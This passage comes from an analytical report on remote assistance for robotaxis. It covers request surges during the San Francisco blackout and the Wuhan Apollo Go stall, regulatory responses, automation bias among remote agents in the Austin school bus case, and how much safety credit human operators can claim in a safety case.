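The model assumes that all 829 cars are on the road together and all have trouble, that operators take requests in order of arrival, that any operator can answer any car, and that no car gives up waiting or solves its own problem. Most of these assumptions make the modeled surge worse than the real one. With 70 operators, 55 minutes of surge would produce well over 2,000 stops of two minutes or more, while Waymo logged 1,593 from all causes in 11 hours. The waits also depend heavily on how long each request takes to answer. At 30 seconds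 per request, they would fall to about two minutes and 35 minutes. The comparison between the two columns is therefore more trustworthy than either wait on its own.

### Alerts, reserves and limits

Waymo now has an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals surge. It should help the company act sooner than it did on December 20, when it suspended service about 55 minutes after the surge began. But the alert doesn't help answer the requests, and it can only go off after a surge has begun. In San Francisco, Waymo had detected dark signals five hours earlier. An alert tied to the power cut would have given it most of the afternoon to withdraw cars, though with such an alert Waymo would also lose rides on days when no surge followed.

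Reserve staff would shorten the wait, but the example with 12 operators would need at least 130 more to avoid a lasting queue. At $30 an hour, keeping those extra operators on duty around the clock would cost about $34 million a year, or roughly 16 cents per mile at the rate Waymo's fleet drove in February. No company is likely to pay that for people who would almost always be idle.

On-call staff are a more plausible reserve, if they can start within minutes. Waymo has more than 100 subject-matter experts available at all hours for major incidents, though it did not say whether they can answer requests from cars. Waymo's certification tests make it hard to bring in other employees during an emergency, but the company could train some office staff in advance to handle one simple type of request. For example, staff trained only to handle requests about traffic lights that have lost power could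 help in a blackout but not in a flood.

Sorting requests by urgency costs less. Before Waymo had explained what happened, Smith suspected that companies have poor systems for ranking and assigning requests when there are too many, and that this could cause even worse delays than the staff shortage. Smith also pointed out that clearing a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as an isolated case. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a kind of triage system.

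However, triage only shifts waiting from some cars to others. If the 70 operators in the example always answered cars outside the blackout first, those cars would hardly wait, but cars inside it would wait 18 minutes instead of 14. Triage helps when the most urgent cars come first. A car in the path of an ambulance should come before one on a quiet street, but operators can only tell the two apart if the city can reach them by phone.

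Limits on fleet size restrict how many cars can get into trouble together. The city asked the commission to make each company write an emergency plan suited to its fleet size, update it as the fleet grows, and test it with public agencies. A cap on the total fleet would be imprecise, because 3,000 cars in 15 cities are less likely to stall together than 3,000 in one. In the example, 139 affected cars are enough to create a lasting queue with 70 operators, and 43 are enough with 12. A more useful limit would cap the number of cars in any area that one failure could affect, relative to the operators on duty. It would also tighten automatically if the company cut staff.

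The cars could also wait where they don't block traffic. Smith has argued for four years that the SAE J3016 standard should set minimum requirements for what counts as a minimal risk condition. On this view, a car that pauses in an active lane when a human driver would not may not qualify as able to manage without a human. If every waiting car pulled out of traffic, even an 88-minute queue would mostly be a problem for the passengers. But it would be hard to find room for hundreds of cars in a congested district, and a car already in the middle of an intersection may have nowhere to go.

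### Asking people less

Waymo's main software remedy was to reduce the cars' requests for help. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, and this added context lets the cars cross dark intersections with fewer requests. Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from three days after the blackout, that this would let the cars navigate "more decisively".

How well this works depends on how many requests it eliminates. In the example with 70 operators, having the affected cars ask every 30 minutes instead of every five would be enough to avoid a lasting queue. With 12 operators, the same change would only shorten the wait from 88 minutes to 64, and the cars would have to go about 100 minutes between requests to avoid a lasting queue. A company with a very small control room therefore needs software that can handle the emergency with almost no human help.

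It is also unclear how much the human answers had added to safety. Waymo wrote that it had set up the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. If agents approved practically every request, this part of Waymo's remote fallback had added delay but very little safety, and Waymo was right to drop many of the checks.

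It is also possible that agents sometimes caught a real problem, such as a police officer directing traffic or a fire engine approaching the intersection. If so, the update removed some protection during blackouts, when such hazards are more common. Waymo has not published the figures that would settle this, which are how often agents refused a request to cross and how often they were right to. The company told the commission that its cars recognized dark signals correctly in the "vast majority" of situations, but recognizing a dark signal is only part of deciding whether to cross.

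Marking a region also applies one decision to many cars. A blackout marker that is wrong or too broad could make hundreds of cars drive less cautiously at once, whereas an agent who wrongly approves a crossing endangers the people around one car. The marker is therefore a possible source of common-cause failure, and someone should probably check it more carefully than a single request. There would be time to do so, since there is only one marker to check.

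Blackout markers don't help with surges that have other causes. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, which could damage roads and cut off power and mobile networks at the same time. Smith noted that if the blackout had taken down all wireless communication, the cars could not have received any remote help.

### Wuhan and other mass stalls

Many robotaxis may have asked for help at once in Wuhan, in central China, on March 31, 2026. At 8:57 pm, police began receiving reports that cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more, according to The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The cars stopped without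 pulling over, some of them in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides (The Next Web, *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan*, 2026). Police reported no injuries, though videos showed rear-end collisions.

Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) describes a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated road. Repeated attempts to reach customer service failed, and a trip that usually takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes another passenger, who waited 10 minutes for help that the car's screen had promised in five. That passenger then pressed the SOS button and within seconds reached a person, who blamed a network fault and suggested getting out.

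Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's central system, and that a driving software fault was less likely. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese article from 100 days after the stall, gives the same explanation more confidently and adds that the lost connection triggered a safety response that stopped the cars in place. Neither Baidu nor the government had confirmed this by July, and FintecDaily reported in September that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause.

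The passengers' accounts don't fully fit a complete loss of contact. The second passenger's SOS call went through, and Lu's car moved off the main carriageway after its SOS system responded. Perhaps the voice line used a separate connection, or some cars reconnected before others.

If the explanation is broadly right, Wuhan was a different kind of failure from San Francisco. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars could request help but had to wait for it, so more operators would have made a difference. In Wuhan, even one operator per car might not have helped. The stalled cars needed software that could get them out of traffic without a connection or, failing that, people to come and move them.

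San Francisco had another mass stall on July 4, 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for fireworks. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) reports that as the crowd left, Waymo cars blocked intersections and trapped some people behind them for over three hours. Some of the cars ran out of charge, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). An operator can't recharge a car remotely, so each of these needed a field crew, which had to get through the same traffic. The reports don't establish whether remote requests also surged. The same arithmetic applies to field crews, but on a slower scale, because a visit takes far longer than a remote answer.

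In November, several Waymo cars stalled when heavy rain flooded San Francisco streets, in places up to three feet deep (Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026)). That event was much smaller, but it had yet another cause, which a blackout marker would not cover.

### What regulators did next

China responded quickly to the Baidu outage in Wuhan. In April, authorities ordered local governments to inspect their road-testing programs, and by the end of the month they had stopped issuing new permits, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. Companies could not add cars, start new pilot projects or enter new cities, and Baidu's Apollo Go service in Wuhan stayed closed (The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*). An industry-wide safety review ended in late June, and authorities gradually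 resumed issuing permits in some cities (The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026)). By August, riders could again book Apollo Go cars in some outer districts of Wuhan, FintecDaily reported.

A new mandatory national standard followed. The version finished in June requires automated driving systems to respond sensibly on their own when the connection is unstable or remote assistance fails, according to 凤凰网. This requirement addresses the apparent problem in Wuhan more directly than any staffing rule could. The final text, which takes effect on July 1, 2027, also covers remote assistance, TechNode reported.

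The American response was slower and milder. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) contrasted China's freeze with the lack of any US federal law on automated vehicles. In California, the commission asked questions and San Francisco held its hearing, where the city's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, complained that first responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for robotaxis. Waymo representatives accepted that moving the cars should not be the responders' job. But the company had told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules to address.

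In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from freeways after they had driven into work zones, and Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets (Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). This was the strongest action against Waymo in California that year, and it was unrelated to mass stalls.

Outsiders know from California's process how many Waymo cars were in the blackout, how often they stopped and when the surge began. Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to publish the findings of its investigation, but five months later the public still had no official explanation, which leaves other companies and cities with little to learn from. Even in California, the information has large gaps. Waymo would not tell the March hearing how many cars it has per remote operator, although it had published the number of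 cars and the number of operators two weeks earlier, and it gave no date for increasing its capacity to respond.

Shanghai went back to staffing ratios. Its new measures for test and demonstration vehicles require one remote safety officer per vehicle by default, or one per three with special approval, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide. At one per three, the 3,000 cars in the queue example would have 1,000 operators, far more than the surge would need. Those operators would still need a working connection. If a car gets stuck anyway, the company must dispatch someone within 15 minutes. That is easy for one car, but a stall the size of Wuhan's would require around 100 dispatches in the same 15 minutes.

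## Do remote operators judge, or only confirm what the robot proposes?

Remote operators add little safety if they approve whatever the software proposes, even if an operator is free for every request. This is hard to detect from outside, because an operator who studied the scene and one who clicked without looking can send the same answer.

### How a confirmation works

In a confirmation, the software generates a question or a proposed maneuver, an operator answers within seconds, and the software decides whether to act on the answer.

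Waymo and May Mobility describe the operator's role differently. In Waymo's letter to Markey, the agent supplies "a piece of data or advice", which the software may use or reject. May Mobility's agents suggest or approve choices that may take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". Because their approval can permit an exception, giving it carelessly may do more damage than answering a routine question carelessly. May Mobility's software must still validate the choice, and can reject, adjust or delay it.

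Both companies therefore describe a check by a person followed by a check by software. The second check helps only if it can catch what the first one missed. An operator may answer carelessly, believing the software will block anything dangerous, even though the request was sent because the software could not determine whether the action was safe.

Other companies make similar promises. Nuro wrote that its software overrides remote inputs that could create a safety risk, and Zoox wrote that its robotaxis would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality. Waymo wrote that its software can refuse "any guidance it deems unsafe", but the software must first recognize the danger. In Waymo's example, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. The car's sensors could track the cyclist, so the software had evidence against the suggestion. It has much less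 evidence for checking guidance about what something in the scene means.

### The Austin school bus

At about 7:55 am on January 12, 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with a 35 mph limit. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The best account of what followed is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

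An empty Waymo car approaching the school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove past, on the Waymo's side of the road. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. There was no crash. The morning was clear and dry, so bad weather doesn't explain the answer.

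The car noticed the problem, a person answered, and the answer took effect, so three of the test's four steps succeeded. The person failed at the remaining step, judging the situation, and that failure alone was enough to undo a correct stop.

The agent seems to have contradicted the car's software rather than confirmed its proposal. The car had stopped, which suggests that the software had detected a possible active school bus, and the agent answered "No." The agent may still have answered out of habit. If most such questions concern parked buses, "No" is nearly always right and easy to give without looking closely. The four cars that had already driven past may also have made the bus seem inactive. These explanations are guesses, since NTSB has not said what the agent saw or how long the agent looked.

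School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), overstated the agency's findings. In its own account, the NTSB described its information as preliminary and said it was still determining the probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months, and none had appeared by early December 2026.

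Remote agents' mistakes are also unlikely to explain all of Waymo's school bus violations. Austin's school district recorded 19 and Atlanta's schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo said it had finished updating its software by mid-November 2025, but most of the incidents came after that. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, began examining whether the update had worked. The number of other cars that drove on because of an agent's answer is unknown.

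*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has received no school bus citation since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record the violation. Koopman notes that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras. Elsewhere, an agent could give the same wrong answer and the public would probably never hear of it.

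### What the software can refuse

Five weeks after the Austin incident, Waymo assured Markey in a letter that its software could refuse unsafe guidance. In Austin, though, the car had accepted a wrong one-word answer and driven past a stopped school bus. Markey had also asked for details of any crash, disengagement or near miss to which remote assistance contributed. Waymo treated that information as confidential, and the NTSB published the Austin case two weeks later. Motional reported no such crash or near miss to Markey.

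Software can check a remote operator's suggested path against the objects it detects, but it can't check an answer about a bus's signals in the same way if its own reading of those signals is uncertain. The protection against bad advice is therefore weakest on the questions where the software most needs advice.

One remedy is for the car to take the safe action regardless of the operator's answer. Waymo already does this after a suspected collision. The car asks an operator to confirm what happened, but should pull over with or without the confirmation. A similar rule could keep a car stopped for as long as its cameras detected anything resembling an extended stop arm, unless two agents separately told it to go. The car would sometimes wait needlessly near parked buses, but the added safety seems worth the delay.

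### Why people accept wrong proposals

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount evidence against them. According to earlier research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this bias leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to miss problems that the machine did not flag (errors of omission). Remote agents mostly see only the cases that cars send in, so the experiments below concern wrong advice.

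*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested 193 people on a task fairly close to a fleet operator's. In each of 120 missions, software recommended one of two uninhabited vehicles, and the participant had 60 seconds to accept it or choose the other. The recommendation was correct in 65% of missions for some participants and 90% for others. Some participants saw only the software's scores for each vehicle, while others also saw how it had calculated them.

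With the fuller explanation, participants rejected 76% of the bad recommendations from the less reliable software, but only 65% of those from the more reliable software. With the shorter explanation, reliability made no significant difference. This is only modest evidence that reliable software makes people less careful. The study shows more clearly that participants failed to reject roughly a quarter to a third of the bad recommendations, even though the instructions warned them about errors and they got feedback after every mission. Remote operators may not learn that an answer was wrong until much later, if at all.

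People may also abandon a correct judgment when a machine disagrees. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran simulated drone missions with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with an enemy or civilian symbol, and had to say which symbol one of the images had carried. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58.3% of the time in the laboratory and 67.3% online. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online.

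These participants could not look at the symbols again, so they had only an uncertain memory to compare with the robot's answer. An operator with live video can look again, so the experiment probably overstates how often operators would defer to the robot.

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed an automated maneuver adviser 75.3% of the time when it was right and 56.6% when it was wrong, so they noticed some of its errors, but not reliably. Showing them more of the adviser's reasoning made no significant difference when the advice was wrong.

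Trained operators may be less prone than study volunteers to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it enough. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine recruited online workers with no stake in the outcome. People may check advice more when they have a reason to. Waymo gives its agents a reason, because those who make a mistake lose their certification until they retrain, but this works only for mistakes that Waymo finds.

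A quick decision doesn't prove that the operator was careless. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that research on whether time pressure worsens automation bias has produced mixed results, and that the effect may depend on the task.

### When almost every proposal is right

Suppose two operators are each asked to confirm the same million proposals, of which one in 1,000 is wrong. The first checks every proposal, catches 60% of the errors, and wrongly refuses 1% of the good proposals. The second approves everything. These numbers are illustrative, though 60% is not far below the share of errors that Gegoff's participants caught.

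| | Operator who checks | Operator who always agrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong proposals caught | 600 | 0 |
| Wrong proposals approved | 400 | 1,000 |
| Good proposals refused | 9,990 | 0 |
| Share of answers that are right | 98.96% | 99.9% |

The operator who never checks the robot's proposals gets a better score than the careful operator. Only about one in 18 of the careful operator's refusals is justified, which could easily look like poor performance to a manager.

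With 9,990 needless refusals for 600 catches, the checking is worthwhile if a wrong approval does more than about 17 times as much harm as a needless refusal. Driving past a school bus while children are boarding is easily harmful enough if the alternative is a minute's delay, but choosing the slower of two lanes is not.

As the software improves, a careful operator compares even less favorably with one who always agrees. If only one proposal in 10,000 is wrong, the same careful operator catches 60 errors and needlessly refuses 9,999 correct proposals, or 167 for every catch, while the operator who always agrees is right 99.99% of the time.

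Ordinary quality checks may not show whether an agent is judging the robot's proposals or only confirming them. Waymo reviews samples of its agents' work. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, a random sample of 500 answers has a 61% chance of containing no wrong proposals. In that case, an agent who always agreed would get a perfect score, and probably a good handling time too.

Waymo also hired TÜV SÜD, a certification company, to conduct an audit in 2025, and the auditors spent several days at one of Waymo's remote assistance centers. By Waymo's account, they examined training, daily operations and whether the work was assistance rather than driving. Waymo doesn't mention anyone measuring how often agents catch wrong proposals.

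### What would show real judgment

A company could start by publishing how often its operators disagree with the software. Markey asked what share of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan, but Waymo and May Mobility withheld the figure. A refusal rate near zero would suggest either that operators approve proposals without checking them or that the questions weren't worth asking. A higher rate wouldn't prove that operators use judgment. The careful operator in the example catches 600 errors by refusing about 1.06% of proposals, but someone who refused the same share at random would catch only about 11.

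Planting errors is a more direct test. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes drills to check whether people rely too heavily on AI. A control room could run such a drill by adding recorded scenes with wrong proposals to an agent's queue, without connecting the answers to a real car. Ten cases would be enough to expose an agent who always agrees, because an agent who catches 60% of errors would miss all ten in only about one of 10,000 such drills. Measuring an agent's catch rate to within about 10 percentage points would take around 100 cases.

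Waymo already trains agents on playback of real events, so it should have plenty of material for drills. Agents must not be able to tell which cases are planted, and the company should pause the drills during a request surge. It should also count needless refusals, since an agent could pass the drills by refusing everything.

The wording of the question also matters. The Austin prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could have been an answer to either. A better prompt might ask what the vehicle's lights and stop arms were doing and include "can't tell" as an answer. The agent would then have to look for the relevant detail before replying.

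Open questions can make operators slower and less accurate. In a later experiment on managing uninhabited vehicles, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* that people decided faster and more accurately when software gave them a recommendation, but seemed to examine the other information more closely without one. A compromise is to show the recommendation only after the operator has answered. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance, but Holbrook's participants also decided first, and most still deferred to the machine. The system should therefore save the first answer and keep the car stopped if the operator changes it without new evidence.

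Operators can also work out a solution themselves. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) had 23 people guide automated vehicles through roadworks using path planning, trajectory guidance and waypoints, with up to four vehicles requesting help at once. An operator who has to lay out a route can't simply approve a proposed one, though the route they choose may still be bad.

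Time per decision is useful mainly as a warning sign. Operators may not be checking the robot's proposals if they answer before they could have viewed the relevant camera, or if they spend no longer on hard cases than on easy ones. In the 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, correct decisions took an average of 14.3 seconds with the more reliable software and 17.2 seconds with the less reliable software. If decision times fall in a control room, operators may therefore be getting more skilled or trusting the robot more. Only the catch rate, the share of the robot's wrong proposals that operators catch, would distinguish the two.

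### Models that explain cases to the operator

*FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a language model to help operators decide where to look. Each car sends a compact message with the road layout, the objects it has detected and its planned path. A model in the cloud describes the scene, evaluates the plan and scores its urgency from 0, for safe and efficient, to 10, for an immediate safety problem. The message is about 40 kilobytes, compared with 25 megabytes for raw images, which makes it more practical to monitor a large fleet. The system could also flag a bad plan when the car has not asked for help.

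In a test on 1,982 recorded samples, some with deliberately flawed plans, FleetAgent scored urgency incorrectly on 12.12%, or about 240. A score counted as incorrect if it was lower than the human-verified label or more than two points higher, so the figure doesn't show how many dangerous plans the model rated as safe. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, failed on 13.63% when it received the information as text, so FleetAgent's advantage was small. FleetAgent took an average of 4.4 seconds to respond, which is acceptable for a stopped car but too slow for an imminent collision.

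A more serious weakness is that FleetAgent depends on what the car's software detects. If that software misses a pedestrian, the model may describe a clear road, and an operator who trusts the description will repeat the mistake. The messages contain objects' positions, headings and predicted paths, but Peng and colleagues don't list the state of a bus's lights or stop arms. A system limited to those messages could not have corrected the agent in Austin.

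Explanations also don't reliably make people more critical. According to research summarized in *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. Highlighting a stop arm in the video would therefore probably help more than a fluent paragraph about the scene. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested a vehicle adviser that was 75% reliable. People used its advice better when they could see its reasoning, but not when they could see its confidence, so urgency scores may add little to an operator's judgment of a particular case.

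FleetAgent seems more promising for ranking cases than for judging them. Peng and colleagues tested it only offline and left studies with human operators to future work, so nobody yet knows whether it would help operators find errors or whether they would simply agree with it, as they might with the robot.

### What a quick answer can add

A fast, narrow answer can still be valuable. People can often recognize a school bus at a glance, and a well-chosen question directs them to the one fact the software lacks. Remote agents also do useful work besides confirming proposals. The NTSB reported that after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the curb.

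A yes-or-no answer can add a lot of information, depending on how reliable the agent is and how sure the software already was. Suppose the software thinks there is a 50% chance that a bus's signals are active, and an agent answers such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance falls to 5%.

If the software had instead been 90% sure that the signals were active, the odds would have been 9 to 1, and a "No" from the same agent would have multiplied them by 0.05 ÷ 0.95. That would leave about a 32% chance that the signals were active, far too high for the car to drive on. A second "No" from an independent agent would reduce it to about 2.4%. Software that weighed answers this way could benefit from quick replies without treating any single one as final.

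An agent who says "No" to every such question adds no information, because the answer is the same whether or not the signals are active, so the software's estimate should stay at 90%. To weigh answers properly, a company needs to know how often its agents wrongly say "Yes" and how often they wrongly say "No", which it can learn from planted errors. The second agent also has to be independent in practice. If a truck blocks the camera's view of the stop arm, two agents watching the same video may make the same mistake.

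## How much safety credit can remote operators be given?

A company that knows how often its remote operators catch errors still has to estimate how much they reduce risk. That estimate is the operators' safety credit. It belongs in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until evidence can support each. Waymo's broadest claim is that its ride service poses no unreasonable risk. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains Waymo's method, which sorts hazards into three kinds. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle's design, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioral hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to someone. In-service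 operational hazards come from other parts of running the service, such as an intruder getting into the car. For each kind, Waymo sets criteria that the remaining risk must meet.

A claim involving remote operators might be that a robotaxi stopped in traffic doesn't stay there long enough to create unreasonable risk. The argument could be that software moves most of these cars, operators free most of the others, and field crews collect the rest. The evidence would include records of how long cars stood still, drill results, and staffing logs.

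Waymo's method tests whether the argument is credible, whether the evidence is credible, and whether the company does what its documents describe. The example could fail the first test if whatever stopped the cars also cut them off from the operators, the second if all the drills took place on quiet days, and the third if the control room had fewer people than the argument assumes.

Favarò and colleagues acknowledge the concern that companies will fill a safety case with favorable evidence, and hope that publishing the method will reduce that concern. But they didn't publish the safety case itself, so outsiders can't see how much credit, if any, Waymo gives its remote agents. The paper treats the whole ride service as what must be safe and lists remote assistance among the service's support functions. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, similarly argues for judging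 whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires companies to make a safety case. Its publisher, UL, describes it as a response to the loss of a human operator who could deal with faults. The standard sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass mark, so it doesn't establish how much safety credit an operator should get. According to ANSI, its scope also excludes human drivers' vigilance and ability to take over, though it generally covers the vehicle's part in a change of control. A company that uses remote drivers therefore needs other evidence that they are ready to drive.

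### Where an operator can earn credit

Favarò and colleagues describe harm as the end of a chain in which something triggers a hazard, the hazard exposes someone to danger, and nobody brings the situation under control in time. An operator can break this chain at different points.

An operator who correctly tells a stopped car that a school bus is loading children prevents a hazard. An operator who gets a stalled car out of a fast lane limits the consequences of an existing hazard, because other drivers have less time to hit the car. Work that only restores service earns no safety credit.

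An average success rate across all requests is a poor basis for safety credit. If 99% of requests concern harmless things such as litter, empty cabins and delivery vans, an operator could fail every dangerous one and still succeed 99% of the time. Credit should depend on how often operators fail on dangerous demands, the occasions when someone may get hurt unless the operator responds correctly.

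### The tenfold rule in process plants

Engineers at chemical plants and fuel depots already quantify human response using layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). They estimate how often something will go wrong, multiply by the chance that each independent protection layer (IPL) fails, and compare the result with a target.

Suppose a tank would overflow once every 10 years without protection. An operator who misses one alarm in 10 reduces that to once in 100 years. Adding an automatic shut-off that fails one time in 100 reduces it to once in 10,000 years.

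A common figure for the operator is one failure in 10, which amounts to a tenfold reduction in risk. In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) accept this figure without further calculation only when four conditions hold. Remote operators meet some of these conditions better than others.

| Condition for the tenfold credit | How a remote operator compares |
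| --- | --- |
| At least 15 minutes to notice, diagnose and act | Often true for a car on a quiet street, but not for one in a fast lane |
| Explicit criteria and instructions for the response | Plausible for routine requests, harder for the unusual scenes that make cars ask |
| No need for several people to respond together | True for simple questions, but not when police or field crews are involved |
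| Feedback on whether the response is working | Available from live video, if the operator keeps watching |

Waymo's agents typically answer within seconds, but that alone doesn't meet the time condition, which concerns how long they have to act before harm occurs. Bridges and colleagues call for more than five minutes even for problems that an operator can diagnose entirely from the control room. These minimums may be too strict for a remote agent who has to answer only one narrow question. A company that misses them can't assume the tenfold figure, but it can still justify a figure through calculation or its own data.

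IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, is slightly stricter. It allows a reduction of less than tenfold for a plant's ordinary control system, which includes operators' actions, according to *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016). *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies give no credit for operators' responses to alarms, while others allow up to a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold figure is therefore a convention that applies under certain conditions, not a measured constant of human performance.

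Chambers works at the laboratory of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and helped assess the fuel industry's layer of protection analysis (LOPA) studies after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot. HSE wants a complete protection layer that can "detect – think – do", but companies often claimed credit for detection alone. HSE refuses credit when an operator has other demands on their time or relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm.

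The job of a remote operator who covers dozens of cars includes other demands, so the company would have to claim credit for the whole pool of operators by showing that someone will be free to answer. That may be easy on an ordinary day. With 70 operators in the earlier queue example, only about one request in 300 had to wait.

HSE's rule about sensors is harder to satisfy, because remote operators usually depend on the car's own software and cameras. Operators would get no credit for protecting people against hazards that the software overlooks. They might get some if a separate system raised the alarm, for example by flagging every car that had been stopped in a traffic lane for two minutes.

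Bridges and colleagues also rule out credit for a person correcting their own mistake, because whatever caused it, such as fatigue or a missing instruction, may still be present. So a remote agent who wrongly tells a car to go can't also be counted as the safeguard against that mistake.

### Estimating how often people fail

Human reliability analysis is a group of methods for estimating how often people make errors in a particular task. An analyst breaks the task into steps and examines what could go wrong at each one. Methods such as HEART and THERP then provide error probabilities and adjust them for conditions like time pressure, poor displays or unfamiliar work. For example, if operators answer a routine question wrongly 2% of the time, and time pressure makes errors five times as likely, the estimate becomes 10%.

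The accuracy of the result depends on how closely the analysis matches the real job. In the studies that HSE reviewed, engineers rarely did the task analysis, and some took error rates from unrelated situations. Others considered the operator but ignored the operator's equipment. Chambers also sees no easy way to show that operators remain as reliable as originally estimated. This is a particular problem for remote agents, who may check proposals less carefully after months in which nearly all of them were right.

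### How one bad day uses up the credit

Suppose a remote operator fails one dangerous demand in 10 on ordinary days. Now suppose that 5% of dangerous demands come in surges, when nobody answers. The overall chance of failure is:

0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145

So the operator fails 14.5% of the time rather than 10%. If half of the dangerous demands come in surges, the failure rate is 55%. The table shows how this affects the safety credit and how little a much better operator can help.

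| Dangerous demands in unanswered surges | Operator who ordinarily fails 1 in 10 | Operator who ordinarily fails 1 in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% fail, 10-fold reduction | 1% fail, 100-fold reduction |
| 5% | 14.5% fail, 6.9-fold reduction | 6% fail, 17-fold reduction |
| 20% | 28% fail, 3.6-fold reduction | 21% fail, 4.8-fold reduction |
| 50% | 55% fail, 1.8-fold reduction | 50.5% fail, 2-fold reduction |

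When many robots need help at once, some demands go unanswered, which limits how much remote operators can reduce risk, however well trained they are. If 5% of dangerous demands go unanswered, even an operator who handles all the others perfectly reduces risk only 20-fold. If more than 10% go unanswered, the reduction is less than tenfold.

Surges can be very rare and still account for 5% of dangerous demands. For example, a fleet might have one dangerous demand on each of 364 ordinary days and 20 on the day of a blackout. That day would account for 20 of the year's 384 dangerous demands, or 5.2%.

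Next, suppose better software eliminates nine out of 10 ordinary demands but doesn't help in the blackout. That leaves about 56 dangerous demands a year, 20 of them on the day of the blackout. The operators' overall failure rate rises from about 15% to 42%, even though they are no worse at the job. The fleet is safer, because unanswered or mishandled demands fall from about 56 a year to 24. But the operators' credit shrinks from nearly sevenfold to 2.4-fold, so a safety case that still used the old figure would overstate their contribution.

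A power cut can cause a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly separate protections. It can knock out traffic lights, so that more cars need help, and also disable the mobile network that carries their requests and jam the streets that field crews need. The San Francisco blackout overloaded both Waymo's remote agents and its hotline for first responders.

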